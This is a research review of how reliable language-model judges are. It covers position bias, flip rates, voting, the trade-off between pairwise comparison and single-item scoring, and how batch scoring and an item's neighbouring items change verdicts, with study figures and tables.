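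Vardasbi, Penha and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Repetition for Mitigating Position Bias in LLM-Based Ranking*, ran this test on five datasets with three unnamed models. They had the judge compare each pair twelve times in each order, at a temperature of 0.1. For 94–99% of pairs, the judge gave the same answer all twelve times in at least one of the orders. They suggest that this happens when the judge's preference and its position bias favor the same item, and that the answers may vary in the other order because the two conflict.

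The direction of the bias also changed from pair to pair. On one preference dataset, a judge was consistent on 46% of pairs, favoured whichever response came first on 25%, and favoured whichever came second on 29%. An average over that dataset would show almost no bias, although order affected more than half of the pairs.

Some published figures are averages of this kind. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first response's win rate was from 50% for 21 judges. The distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, and reasoning and frontier models generally did better than small ones. Gemini did not favor either position overall, but its average does not show how many of its verdicts would have changed with the order.

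Language-model judges often change their verdict when the order of the two items is swapped. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* found that swapping pairs of summaries, with ties not allowed, changed 24% of GPT-OSS-120b's verdicts and 53% of DeepSeek-V3.1's. Choosing at random would change 50%. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot responses that contain advertising, found an average of 31% across eight judges, and the lowest rate was 24%. These rates compare one verdict in each order, so they include chance as well as position bias.

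*The Coin Flip Judge?* tested how much a judge's verdict varies when it repeats the same comparison. It used 29 questions in ten categories, each with one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair 50 times at a temperature of 1, with the responses in random order each time. The flip rate is the share of the 50 verdicts that differ from the most common one. It averaged 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but the instability was concentrated in a minority of questions. The medians were 4% and 6%, while eight of the 29 questions had rates above 20% for each judge. The highest rate was 56%, which can exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

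The share of verdicts in the minority is lower than the rate at which two runs disagree. For example, if 14% of the verdicts on a question with two possible outcomes are in the minority, two randomly chosen runs will disagree about 24% of the time (2 × 0.14 × 0.86).

At a temperature of 0, the averages fell to 2.8% and 7.9%. Since the order varied at random, the flips mix chance with position bias, and the results don't show how much each contributed. The paper reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the first response, because response A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions. But GPT-4o-mini had written every response A, so it may have preferred its own work, as the paper acknowledges.

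Voting reduces the effect of chance. In the same study, a single verdict matched the majority of the 50 verdicts in 87% of cases, three votes matched it in about 90%, and eleven in 95%. On the less stable half of the questions, reaching 90% agreement took 15 votes. Voting doesn't remove position bias, though. If every call uses the same order, more votes only make the biased answer look more certain, so the votes should be split evenly between the two orders.

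Vardasbi and colleagues reduced the number of judge calls by making one call in each order and repeating both only while the votes were tied. This took 3 to 9 calls per pair on average and was as accurate as always making 24.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that a ranking suffers little when judges change their verdicts on close pairs after the two items are swapped. To test this, it had six judges compare school texts for readability and used a reference ranking that teachers had also produced by comparing pairs. After a swap, GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict on 66% of the closest quarter of pairs and 96% of the most distant quarter. Gemma-3-4B kept only 22% of its verdicts overall, and when its verdict changed, it had almost always chosen whichever text came first. Yet the ranking from its verdicts had a correlation of 0.68 with the teachers' ranking, compared with 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano,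 which kept 78% of its verdicts.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a win by the weaker item is stronger evidence against the ranking when the two items' scores are further apart. At a gap of 0.1, the stronger item should win only 52% of the time, so a loss is unremarkable, but at a gap of 3 it is strong evidence that the ranking is wrong. Across the six judges and two collections of texts, consistency on distant pairs was the only one of five common measures that clearly predicted how well a judge ranked. Twelve data points are too few to rule out a moderate effect for the other four.

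### Cycles

Three verdicts can also contradict one another. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no ranking fits all three. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to only these verdicts gives the items equal strengths, so a user who sees only the strengths can't tell that there was a cycle.

Full cycles seem to be rare. *Pair Difficulty Matters* found them in 0.0% of groups of three for all six judges on both collections. In nearly all the contradictions, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie. This happened in 4% to 29% of the groups. Tripathi and colleagues used a broader definition, in which A beats B and B beats C but A fails to beat C. They found this in 7.6% of cases with Llama-3-70B and 10.8% with Llama-3-8B, both now old models.

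*TrustJudge* treats contradictions that involve ties as faults, while *Pair Difficulty Matters* argues that they can be correct. Suppose three essays have true qualities of 5.0, 5.4 and 5.8, and the judge can't detect a difference smaller than 0.5. It will call the first two equal and the last two equal, but still prefer the best essay to the worst. For ranking, the view in *Pair Difficulty Matters* is more convincing. But a tie should then be read as "too close to call", because treating tied essays as equal would make the best and worst equal too.

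### When scores and comparisons disagree

*TrustJudge* measured how often a judge's scores conflict with its comparisons. It counts tied scores as a conflict if the judge picks a winner when comparing the two items, so a coarse scale can produce conflicts even if the judge never prefers the lower-scored item.

The study used questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two common chatbot tests. The conflict measure used 10,800 pairs of responses. To measure contradictions among comparisons, the study took sets of four or five responses and reported the share of sets with at least one inconsistent group of three. A set of five contains ten groups of three, so these rates are much higher than the share of individual groups that are inconsistent.

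| Judge | Score conflicts, before | After | Sets of five with a contradiction, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 29.2% | 54.7% | 17.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7% | 23.8% | 37.0% | 8.5% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3% | 14.9% | 15.2% | 4.4% |
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 22.6% | 24.3% | 6.0% |

For scores, the remedy takes the weighted mean on a 100-point scale and converts it back to the original scale. For comparisons, it adds the probabilities from both orders, as in the example with X and Y. Both methods work without extra training but need access to the probabilities.

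Much of the improvement comes from having fewer ties. Weighted means are seldom exactly equal, which removes most of the conflicts in which two responses get equal scores but the comparison picks a winner. Adding probabilities likewise breaks many of the ties that cause contradictions among comparisons. Accuracy rose by less. The share of comparisons that matched the human-checked answer went from 80.4% to 81.6% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 78.7% to 81.5% for GPT-4o, while the smallest judge gained almost seven points. These gains are hard to interpret because a tie counted as wrong whenever one response was better, so breaking ties at random would also have raised accuracy. *TrustJudge* shows that the method makes a judge's outputs more consistent, but gives weaker evidence that it makes them more correct.

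### The case against comparison

Seeing two responses together can draw a judge's attention to differences that shouldn't matter. Tripathi and colleagues tested this with four open judges (Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 3B and Qwen2.5 72B). They wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to assess only whether a response followed the rules. GPT-4 took responses that followed every rule and made them sound more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, without breaking any rule.

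The correct verdict on an original and its rewrite was a tie. When scoring on a scale from 1 to 7, the four judges gave the two equal scores in 85–93% of cases. When comparing them directly, the judges called a tie in only 2–7% of cases, even though the prompt allowed ties.

In a separate experiment with ordinary responses from MT-Bench, Tripathi and colleagues recorded which of two responses each judge preferred. They then had a model rewrite the other response in one of the three styles, without changing its facts, and asked the judge again. The rewrite reversed about 35% of preferences when judges compared the responses, but only about 9% when they scored them. The three styles had nearly the same effect.

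That 35% is hard to interpret because MT-Bench questions are open-ended, so a clearer or politer answer may really be better, and because the study had no neutral rewrite to show how often any change of wording would reverse a verdict. The formatting test is easier to interpret because tone had nothing to do with the task. In another version of that test, Tripathi and colleagues made only the rule-breaking response assertive. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-72B then chose the wrong response much more often in comparisons, especially when it broke only one or two of the three rules, but their scores for individual responses were about as accurate as before.

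A ranking can magnify the problem. When Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the responses of the three lowest-ranked chatbots to sound more assertive, those chatbots rose sharply in a ranking based on comparisons, while a ranking based on scores changed less.

*The Comparative Trap*, by Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), tested several judges on two kinds of pairs. On 319 adversarial pairs, where the worse response looked good but didn't follow the instruction, judges did better when they scored each response separately than when they compared the two. GPT-3.5 picked the right response 52% of the time when scoring and 36% when comparing, and GPT-4o did so 88% and 86% of the time. On ordinary MT-Bench pairs, comparing worked better. GPT-4o agreed with people 69% of the time when comparing and 52% when scoring.

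Jeong and colleagues also read the judges' explanations for 100 wrong comparisons on the adversarial pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response and then chosen it anyway. Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge write a separate analysis of each response before comparing the two. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these pairs to 54% but hardly changed GPT-4o's.

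Citations can still sway newer judges. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took answers to factual questions and added source labels and other citation-like material to one copy of each, without changing the content. GPT-5.5 preferred the copy with citations 86% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 51% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47%. Citations and source labels had more influence than added text, so extra length did not explain the effect. The study used only comparisons, so it can't show whether single-item scores would have been affected less.

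### The case for comparison

Some differences are hard to see without something to compare. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues (2026), in *PERSEVALBENCH*, tested whether judges notice when an assistant misuses what it knows about a user. Each of their 403 scenarios has a correct response and one with a single planned error, and the two are otherwise as similar as possible in style, detail and accuracy. In one scenario, a user who insisted on a fully online degree gets more regular working hours and says a hybrid course would be fine. The correct response takes this change into account when recommending courses, while the other still filters out everything that isn't online.

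The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, Kimi K2.5, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-32B. When they scored each response alone from 1 to 5, the correct response got the higher score in 63.0% of pairs, and the scores tied in 35.9%. When they compared the two responses, they chose the correct one 89.0% of the time and chose the same response in both orders for 90.5% of pairs.

Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues do not take this as evidence that the judges understand the errors. Showing the responses together reveals the one place where they differ, but a user of a real assistant normally gets only one response. A comparison also doesn't show whether the worse response ignored something relevant or used something irrelevant, a distinction the judges often got wrong when they saw only one response.

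Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, makes a different argument for comparison, based on ranking chatbots. Differences between chatbots' average scores come partly from quality and partly from one judge's particular liking for some of them. Asking more questions reduces other noise, but a judge's liking for a chatbot stays. With unlimited questions, the reliability of a single judge therefore approaches

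$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_{sj}^2},$$

where σ²ₛ is the variance between chatbots and σ²ₛⱼ is the variance from individual judges' likings. If these are 4 and 1, for example, reliability can never exceed 0.8.

On MT-Bench, Anand estimated this ceiling at 0.60 for scores from 0 to 5 with a panel of nine judges, or 0.80 with only the six current judges. The estimate for comparisons in both orders was 0.99, but it was based on 11 chatbots, while the estimates for scores were based on 42. Judges still showed position bias, and a chatbot won 8.6 percentage points more often when its response came first. That is more than the roughly 7-point improvement that papers typically claim from win rates. A high ceiling also shows only that judges agree with one another, which they may do because they share a bias, such as a preference for confident prose.

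Comparison can also outperform rating without being much better at distinguishing items. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) found that comparison's advantage over rating disappeared once both methods were recalibrated. The comparisons had matched the scale of human scores better but had not ranked the papers more accurately.

### Whether the two results conflict

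The results of Tripathi and colleagues seem to conflict with those of *PERSEVALBENCH* because the two used different kinds of pairs. The two responses in the formatting test were equally good, so a tie was the correct verdict, whereas one response in each *PERSEVALBENCH* pair contained an error, so calling a tie meant missing the error.

A coarse scale can hide both irrelevant and real differences between responses. Suppose a judge's impression of one response is worth 3.6 and its impression of another is worth 3.9. On a scale of whole numbers, both get a 4. Rounding prevents a mistake if the difference comes from a more confident tone, but hides a real difference if it comes from better reasoning. A comparison would pick up the difference in either case. A method that often gives ties will therefore reverse its verdict less often when someone adds an irrelevant feature, but it will also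 miss more of the differences that matter.

The figures from *PERSEVALBENCH* fit this explanation. If the scores put 63.0% of pairs in the right order and tied on 35.9%, they put 1.1% in the wrong order. When the scores differed, they were right 98% of the time. Comparisons were right less often, but they also had to decide the pairs on which the scores tied. Breaking those ties at random would raise the scores' accuracy to 81% and narrow the gap with comparison from 26 percentage points to 8.

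In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, both by scoring each response separately and by comparing the two directly. The scores tied on 59.8% of pairs, while the comparisons tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 pairs, the scores tied although the reference labels favoured one response. GPT-5's comparisons picked the favoured response in 78.5% of these pairs, ranging from 66% when the difference was small to 94% when it was large. The benefit of comparison is clearest when choosing between two responses, and comparison did not always help with four responses and a limited number of calls.

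Ties don't explain all of the differences between scoring and comparing. On the adversarial pairs in *The Comparative Trap*, the scores were weighted means, which rarely tie, and they still beat the comparisons. GPT-3.5's 36% when comparing is also worse than guessing, so comparing must have pushed it towards the wrong answers. With GPT-4o the difference was about two percentage points, or six of the 319 pairs. On the ordinary pairs the scores were whole numbers, so ties may explain much of comparison's advantage there.

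It is still unclear how much comparison misleads current judges. Zhao and colleagues tested new models with irrelevant citations but had no single-item scores. *PERSEVALBENCH* tested both single-item scoring and comparison but kept style as equal as possible, which removed the kind of distraction that hurts comparisons most. A fair test would give the same judge both tasks, use weighted means for the scores, and vary whether the pairs contain real differences and whether they contain irrelevant features.

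The same trade-off appears within comparison when the prompt makes ties more likely. Zhao and colleagues gave their judges increasingly strict instructions to ignore citations. GPT-5.5 chose a slightly worse response that had citations in 50.5% of cases with the plain prompt and in none with the strictest. The judges remained at least 93% accurate when one answer was plainly wrong. But when both answers were correct and one had a gap in its reasoning, the stricter prompts led the judges to declare ties, although both human annotators had preferred the complete answer in 91 of 100 cases.

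Removing the distraction before the comparison worked better. Zhao and colleagues used one call to remove the citation styling while keeping the answer and its reasoning, and a second call to compare the results. The judges then chose the more complete answer in 96.5–100% of cases. This method requires twice as many calls and only works for a distraction that someone has already identified.

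## Scoring many items in one prompt: methods, savings and accuracy

Batch scoring lets the judge compare each item with the rest of the batch and still returns a score for each one, whereas a pairwise comparison shows the judge only two items and returns only a winner. Batch scoring is also cheaper than single-item scoring, because the judge reads the instructions once per batch instead of once per item.

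### What a shared prompt saves

If the instructions take I tokens, each item takes t tokens, and a prompt holds k items, the judge reads I/k + t tokens per item. Suppose the instructions and examples take 2,000 tokens and each item is a 50-token tweet. The judge reads 2,050 tokens to score one tweet alone, but only 130 per tweet in a batch of 25, a saving of 94%. A batch of 100 lowers this to 70 tokens per tweet, which saves only another 3% of the original 2,050. Batching saves less when items are long. With 2,000-token articles, a batch of 25 saves 48%. These figures assume that providers charge full price for repeated instructions, but many now charge less.

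In *Batch Prompting*, Cheng, Kasai and Yu (2023) made an early case for the method using Codex, an OpenAI model now long out of date. With twelve worked examples in each prompt, asking six questions at a time cut the cost by up to five times. On ten sets of questions, batching changed accuracy by between −4.0 and +3.0 percentage points when they used the batch size that worked best on each set. Accuracy usually fell as batches grew, and it dropped markedly at six questions on four of the five sets where they varied the size. The fivefold saving and the nearly unchanged accuracy therefore come mostly from different batch sizes.

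Savings in time can be smaller than savings in tokens. In *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs*, Hilbig (2026) ran five open models on a laptop and found that putting ten items in each prompt made them only 1.2 to 1.9 times as fast.

### BatchEval: other items as reference points

Human raters usually have both a description of the scale and a memory of other items, while a judge that scores one item at a time has only the description. In *BatchEval*, Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2024) tried to give the judge both, mainly using the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

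The method first divides the items at random into batches of ten. The prompt describes the scale and tells the judge to compare the items with one another. The judge writes a short analysis of every item, without scores, and then gives all ten scores together, with decimals allowed. If it scored each item straight after analysing it, the early scores could not draw on the later analyses.

After the first round, the program sorts all the items by score and cuts the list into ten equal groups. It builds each new batch from one item per group, so every batch runs from weak to strong. The judge scores these batches, and the program mixes them again. After five rounds, each item's final score is the average of its five scores.

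Yuan and colleagues justify the remixing with an identity. If an item receives scores s₁ to s_N with average s̄, and the human score is y, then

$$(\bar s-y)^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-\bar s)^2.$$

The squared error of a judge's average score equals the average squared error of its individual scores minus their variance. Suppose people rate a reply 3 and the judge's five scores are 2, 2.5, 3, 3.5 and 3. The average squared error is 0.30 and the variance is 0.26, so the squared error of the average, 2.8, is only 0.04. A judge that gives 2.5 five times has a smaller average squared error, 0.25, but its scores don't vary, so averaging doesn't reduce the error.

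Under the identity, extra variance helps only when it comes from scores whose errors partly cancel. Adding random noise to every score raises the variance, but it raises the average squared error by at least as much in expectation. The errors did partly cancel in BatchEval, where the scores varied more than in repeated single-item scoring and were also closer to the human scores on average. Much of this variation exists because a score depends on the other items in the prompt, which also makes the score from any one batch hard to trust.

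The table shows results on Topical-Chat, a collection of chatbot replies that people rated on five qualities, such as coherence. Each figure is the average correlation with the human ratings.

| Method (GPT-4) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Single-item scoring | 0.682 |
| Single-item scoring with worked examples | 0.700 |
| BatchEval | 0.752 |
| BatchEval with whole-number scores | 0.739 |
| BatchEval, ranking the items before scoring them | 0.734 |
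| BatchEval with random batches in every round | 0.731 |
| BatchEval, scoring each item straight after its analysis | 0.728 |
| BatchEval with batches of similar quality | 0.671 |

BatchEval cost about 5.3 cents per item, compared with 6.9 cents for plain single-item scoring, which averaged 20 answers.

Scoring items in batches of similar quality worked worse than scoring them alone, although Yuan and colleagues had hoped that grouping close items would help the judge tell them apart. The judge's scale shifted to fit the batch. Suppose ten excellent replies, which would each average 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 3, share a prompt. The judge may give the least impressive of them a 2, although the same reply would score nearly 3 among poor ones. Yuan and colleagues measured the gap between a batch's average score and the average that the same items received over all rounds. Batching strategies with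 larger gaps produced scores that agreed less with people's.

Ranking the items first also lowered the correlation slightly, because the judge then relied too much on that ranking. When Yuan and colleagues deleted the ranking from the judge's answer and asked for scores based on the remaining analyses, the correlation returned to 0.751.

Batching helped some models more than others. On a set of 125 dialogues, it raised the correlation by 0.047 with GPT-4, 0.033 with Llama-2-70B and 0.010 with GPT-3.5. It helped Llama-2-13B only with two or three items per prompt.

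In another test on dialogues, Yuan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens with synonyms and deleted another 5%. The correlation for single-item scoring fell from 0.703 to 0.594, while BatchEval's fell only from 0.750 to 0.747. They interpret this as a sign of robustness, but all the dialogues were damaged in the same way, so each may have kept its standing within its batch. A judge that compares items with one another could therefore miss a decline that affects all of them.

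### Repeating the batch with different neighbours

In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) tested a simpler version of the same idea on search results. The judge saw a query and one or more passages and rated each passage from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (contains the exact answer). They repeated this up to 15 times per passage and averaged the scores. In the most varied batching method, they shuffled all the passages before each repetition, so each passage was grouped with different ones every time.

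They measured the rankings by NDCG@10, which compares the top ten results with the best possible top ten and gives more credit to relevant passages near the top. The table shows the percentages for a private collection of legal documents, with 90 passages per query.

| Judge | One at a time, 1 call | One at a time, 15 calls | Batches of 30, 1 call | Batches of 30, 15 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
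| GPT-4o | 44.9 | 46.8 | 43.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 41.8 | 43.5 | 34.9 | 41.3 |
| Nova Pro | 41.7 | 42.9 | 44.7 | 49.8 |

With GPT-4o, a single pass in batches was slightly worse than scoring passages one at a time, but repetition helped the batches far more. Scoring 90 passages fifteen times takes 45 calls in batches of 30 and 1,350 calls one at a time, and Korikov and colleagues report that repeated single-item scoring was 15.3 times slower. Even a single pass of single-item scoring takes 90 calls, and it did worse than the repeated batches.

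Claude 3 Sonnet was the only judge that ranked the legal passages worse in batches even after 15 calls. On two public collections, all three judges did better in batches after 15 calls, so batching gave better results in eight of the nine comparisons.

Most of the improvement came from changing the prompt, since repeating identical batches raised GPT-4o's result only from 43.6% to 47.1%. Part of the improvement may come from breaking ties. With only four possible scores for 90 passages, many passages tie, and tied passages keep the search engine's order. Averaging scores from 15 different batches breaks more of these ties than averaging 15 answers to the same prompt. Averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each, also breaks ties and needs only one call per passage, but Korikov and colleagues did not test it.

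### Long batches

In the same experiment, accuracy fell when the batch was too large. When all 90 passages shared one prompt in random order, GPT-4o's NDCG@10 after one call was 29.0%, compared with 43.8% with batches of 30. Fifteen calls raised it to 45.1%, still below the single-item result.

In batches of 30, relevant passages received clearly higher scores than irrelevant ones wherever they appeared in the list. In batches of 90, this gap almost disappeared towards the end of the list for all three judges. GPT-4o also made less use of material in the middle of the prompt, a known tendency of language models given long prompts. The longest batches contained about 24,000 words, well within each model's limit, so a batch can fit in the prompt and still be too long to score accurately.

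Testing long batches only on lists sorted in advance can hide this failure. When Korikov and colleagues left the 90 passages in the search engine's order, GPT-4o scored 43.5% after one call. The search engine had already put the most likely passages first, where the judge is best at telling passages apart, and its order also broke ties.

Listwise ranking failed more completely. With shuffled passages, the judges often returned the same sequence of positions regardless of which passages were in them, and the resulting rankings were far worse than the search engine's own.

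*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on tasks such as judging the sentiment of many reviews and giving one combined answer. Performance dropped slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that. The number of items affected performance more than the length of the text. These tasks also require the model to combine its judgments correctly, so the point of collapse may differ in batch scoring.

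### Accuracy with newer models

The strongest evidence for moderately large batches comes from Pipal and colleagues, who had eight commercial models label 3,962 tweets about content moderation in batches of 1, 5, 10, 25, 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000. Trained coders had already labelled the tweets on up to four variables: relevance, whether the tweet presents moderation as a problem or a solution, stance on a US law, and topic.

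For six of the eight models, accuracy at 100 tweets per prompt was within 2 percentage points of single-item accuracy, and token costs were more than 80% lower. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the steadiest, losing at most 1.1 points at any batch size up to 1,000, while the Gemini and Qwen models lost 3 to 4 points by 1,000. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano lost 27 to 36 points in batches of 250 or more and often returned output that the program could not read. These two models reason before answering and only run at temperature 1, whereas the others ran at temperature 0 with reasoning off, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

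The results differed among the four averaged variables. Most models lost 5 to 9 points on relevance by the time batches reached 1,000 tweets, while several models classified topic more accurately in larger batches. Pipal and colleagues suggest that seeing many tweets together helps a model place the boundaries between categories, much as BatchEval's judge used the other replies.

Other studies also find that the safe batch size depends on the model. Fagerberg, Sallander and colleagues (2026), in *Batch Size Effects on Mid‐2025 State‐of‐the‐Art Large Language Model Performance*, had four models screen 790 abstracts for a medical review, of which 93 were relevant. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 98% of the relevant abstracts with all 790 in a single prompt. GPT-5 could not return a valid answer for a batch of 400. GPT-5 mini could, but it found only 48% of the relevant abstracts in batches of 400, compared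 with 88% in batches of 200.

Gemini 2.5 Flash improved with batching, from 85% when given one abstract at a time to 98% in batches of 200. The task may explain this, because the 93 relevant records came from only 53 trials, and the prompt required the model to include further publications from any trial it had already included. A model can't follow that instruction when it is given one abstract at a time.

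Gunes, Florczak and Yildirim (2026), in *Navigating the Prompt Space*, go further and say that one text per prompt is usually not the best choice even for accuracy. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash sort congressional bill titles into topics, with five batch sizes from 1 to 1,000. In more than half of their prompt designs, some larger batch beat single-item labelling. This is weak evidence, because if batch size made no difference, one of the four larger sizes would still score highest in about 80% of designs by chance.

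Models can also return invalid answers when items are batched, and accuracy computed only on the valid answers would not reveal this. In Hilbig's study of 34 political science tasks, putting ten items in a prompt changed each model's average F1, a combined measure of precision and recall, by no more than 0.025. But Gemma 4 26B returned invalid answers for 72% of the items in one task, and in a separate test GPT-5.5 did so for 68% of the items in another.

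Most of these tasks require one short label per item. When each item needs a detailed answer, even tiny batches can reduce accuracy. In *BatchGEMBA*, Larionov and Eger (2025) had models grade translations by finding and classifying each error. GPT-4o's correlation with human grades was 0.613 for one translation per prompt, 0.340 for two and 0.015 for sixteen. Almost all of the answers were correctly formatted, so invalid output was not the cause. Putting two translations in a prompt saved only about a quarter of the tokens and lost nearly half the correlation. GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may do better, but the results on tweets are not evidence that they will.

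### Several variables in one prompt

Pipal and colleagues also tested variable stacking, asking for 4, 10 or 25 variables at once with 25 tweets per prompt. Only the four original variables had human labels. The others, such as sarcasm, were added to make the task larger.

With up to ten variables stacked in one prompt, accuracy stayed within 2.2 points of labelling one variable at a time for every model except GPT-5-nano. With 25 variables, seven models lost between 1.6 and 6.1 points, and GPT-5-nano lost 15.5. Stacking lowered accuracy by about the same amount in batches of 250, so the losses from stacking and batching are additive.

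As a control, Pipal and colleagues wrote a prompt as long as the one with 25 variables, but it asked for only four and filled the remaining space with background text. The models did as well on it as on the short prompt with four variables, so keeping track of many coding schemes caused the loss, not the length of the prompt. The comparison with a single variable is harder to interpret, because the stacked prompts contained 28 worked examples and the single-variable prompts only 4 to 12. The extra examples may have offset some of the harm from stacking.

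Weaker judges seem to lose more accuracy from batching. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), checking several criteria in one call was less accurate than checking them separately in seven of eight settings. The combined call made Qwen2.5-3B, a very small model, more likely to judge a criterion as met, and the size of the increase depended on the criterion's place in the list. The effects on GPT-OSS-20B were smaller.

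### What average accuracy leaves out

Pipal and colleagues argue that the error from moderate batching is acceptable because it is smaller than the disagreement between the human coders, who differed on 6–21% of labels. The two are not comparable, because disagreement between coders includes every label on which they differ, whereas accuracy can stay the same while many labels change, as in the example of the five student answers.

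An overall score can also mislead by improving when batching makes more decisions wrong than it corrects. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, had Llama 3.3 70B screen 2,048 studies for a software engineering review. Moving from single items to batches of 20 raised the F2-score, which gives extra weight to finding relevant studies, from 0.37 to 0.46. But batching corrected only 29 decisions and made 85 correct ones wrong. The higher score is defensible if missing a relevant study is much worse than reading an irrelevant one.

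As Xie and Alanwar point out, most studies of batch scoring measure accuracy and not whether individual decisions change. Few of these studies are designed in a way that could detect such changes. Pipal and colleagues shuffled the tweets once and kept that order in every condition, so at any given batch size, each tweet was always scored alongside the same other tweets. Only 783 tweets were labelled for stance, so the stance result at 1,000 tweets per prompt comes from a single call. Fagerberg and colleagues ran every condition ten times but also kept the abstracts in one fixed order, so their narrow error margins measure how much the model varies on the same batches, not how much its decisions would vary if the abstracts were regrouped.

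## How neighbours, order and slot change a verdict

Measuring how much a verdict depends on its batch requires grading the same items again in different batches. Xie and Alanwar did this for three tasks to test whether verdicts are separable.

### From one item to a flip rate

Suppose a judge sees one comment in many random batches and flags it as harmful in 80% of them. Two moderators now each put the comment in a random batch of their own. The probability that only the first moderator gets a flag is 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, and the probability that only the second does is also 16%. They therefore disagree about this comment 32% of the time. In general, if an item gets a positive decision in a share p of random batches, two random batches disagree about it with probability

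$$2p(1-p).$$

A collection's expected flip rate is the average of this value over its items. An item with p = 0.5 flips half the time and an item with p = 0 or p = 1 never flips, so the expected rate is zero only if every decision is separable.

*Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) uses the same quantity to define a search result's relevance as its probability of being judged relevant, averaged over all the batches it might appear in. The judgment from one batch is a single draw with that probability, so a label of "relevant" doesn't show whether the probability was 0.55 or 1.

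A flip rate also doesn't show how the instability is spread across items. A rate of 16% could mean that every item has p close to 0.91, or that half the items never flip and the other half have p = 0.8.

### What a new batch changes

Xie and Alanwar used 2,000 items for each of three tasks. In one, the judge assessed harm in comments. In another, it graded students' short answers, and only "correct" counted as a pass. In the third, it guessed a customer's star rating from the text of their Yelp review, and four or five stars counted as positive.

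Five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in three random partitions, each of which divided the 2,000 items into 80 batches of 25. The models always chose the most likely token, so random sampling could not flip a verdict. Four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters later repeated the harm and grading tasks.

Almost any change to a prompt flips a few borderline decisions. To see how many, Xie and Alanwar renamed the items' keys (m0 instead of c0), reworded the instruction, and, to measure rounding noise, ran the same prompts one at a time instead of together on the graphics card. The table shows the share of decisions that changed between two random partitions and, in brackets, the largest share that changed in any of these three tests.

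| Judge | Harm | Grading | Stars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 13.3% (4.6%) | 12.9% (4.7%) | 3.9% (2.2%) |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.5% (6.2%) | 11.7% (4.6%) | 3.6% (1.7%) |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 13.0% (4.4%) | 10.7% (4.2%) | 2.9% (1.4%) |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 15.7% (5.9%) | 21.7% (8.4%) | 3.5% (2.1%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 16.2% (6.5%) | 15.6% (8.0%) | 2.9% (1.3%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.0% (3.8%) | 9.1% (2.8%) | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 14.6% (5.5%) | 10.3% (4.7%) | – |
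| Gemma-4-31B | 8.4% (2.6%) | 5.9% (1.8%) | – |
| GLM-4-32B | 11.1% (3.2%) | 10.6% (4.3%) | – |

On harm and grading, a new partition changed 11–22% of the smaller models' decisions and 6–15% of the larger models'. Rounding noise alone changed 0.5–2.1% of the smaller models' decisions. A new partition still changed 6–21% of decisions when every prompt used the reworded instruction.

The instability also affects more items than one would expect from the flip rate. Xie and Alanwar found that, across six batches per item, smaller models gave both a positive and a negative decision to 24.5–49.9% of the items, depending on the model and the task.

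Star ratings were much more stable. The written rating changed for 16–21% of reviews, but about four fifths of those changes were between neighbouring ratings on the same side of the threshold, such as four and five stars. Before the runs, Xie and Alanwar required that, for at least three of the five models, a new partition raise the share of changed decisions at least 2 points above the baselines, even at the low end of the margin of error. All five models met this criterion on grading, but none did on stars. Xie and Alanwar therefore claim a general effect only for tasks with real ambiguity. Guessing stars is an easy task, and the models reached an AUROC of 0.96 on it, compared with 0.72–0.83 on the other two.

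A judge's confidence poorly predicts which items will flip. On harm and grading, items that a model was unsure about when it graded them alone flipped 14–38% of the time, but items it was sure about still flipped 6–21% of the time. Giving only the uncertain items their own prompt would therefore leave many of the flips.

### Order, slot and membership

A new partition changes the order of an item's neighbours, the item's slot, and its membership (which items those neighbours are). To separate the three, Xie and Alanwar built batches that changed only some of them. These are the results for Granite on the grading task:

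| What changes | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Order of the neighbours | 14.9% |
| Order and slot | 20.6% |
| Order and membership | 20.4% |
| Order, slot and membership | 21.9% |

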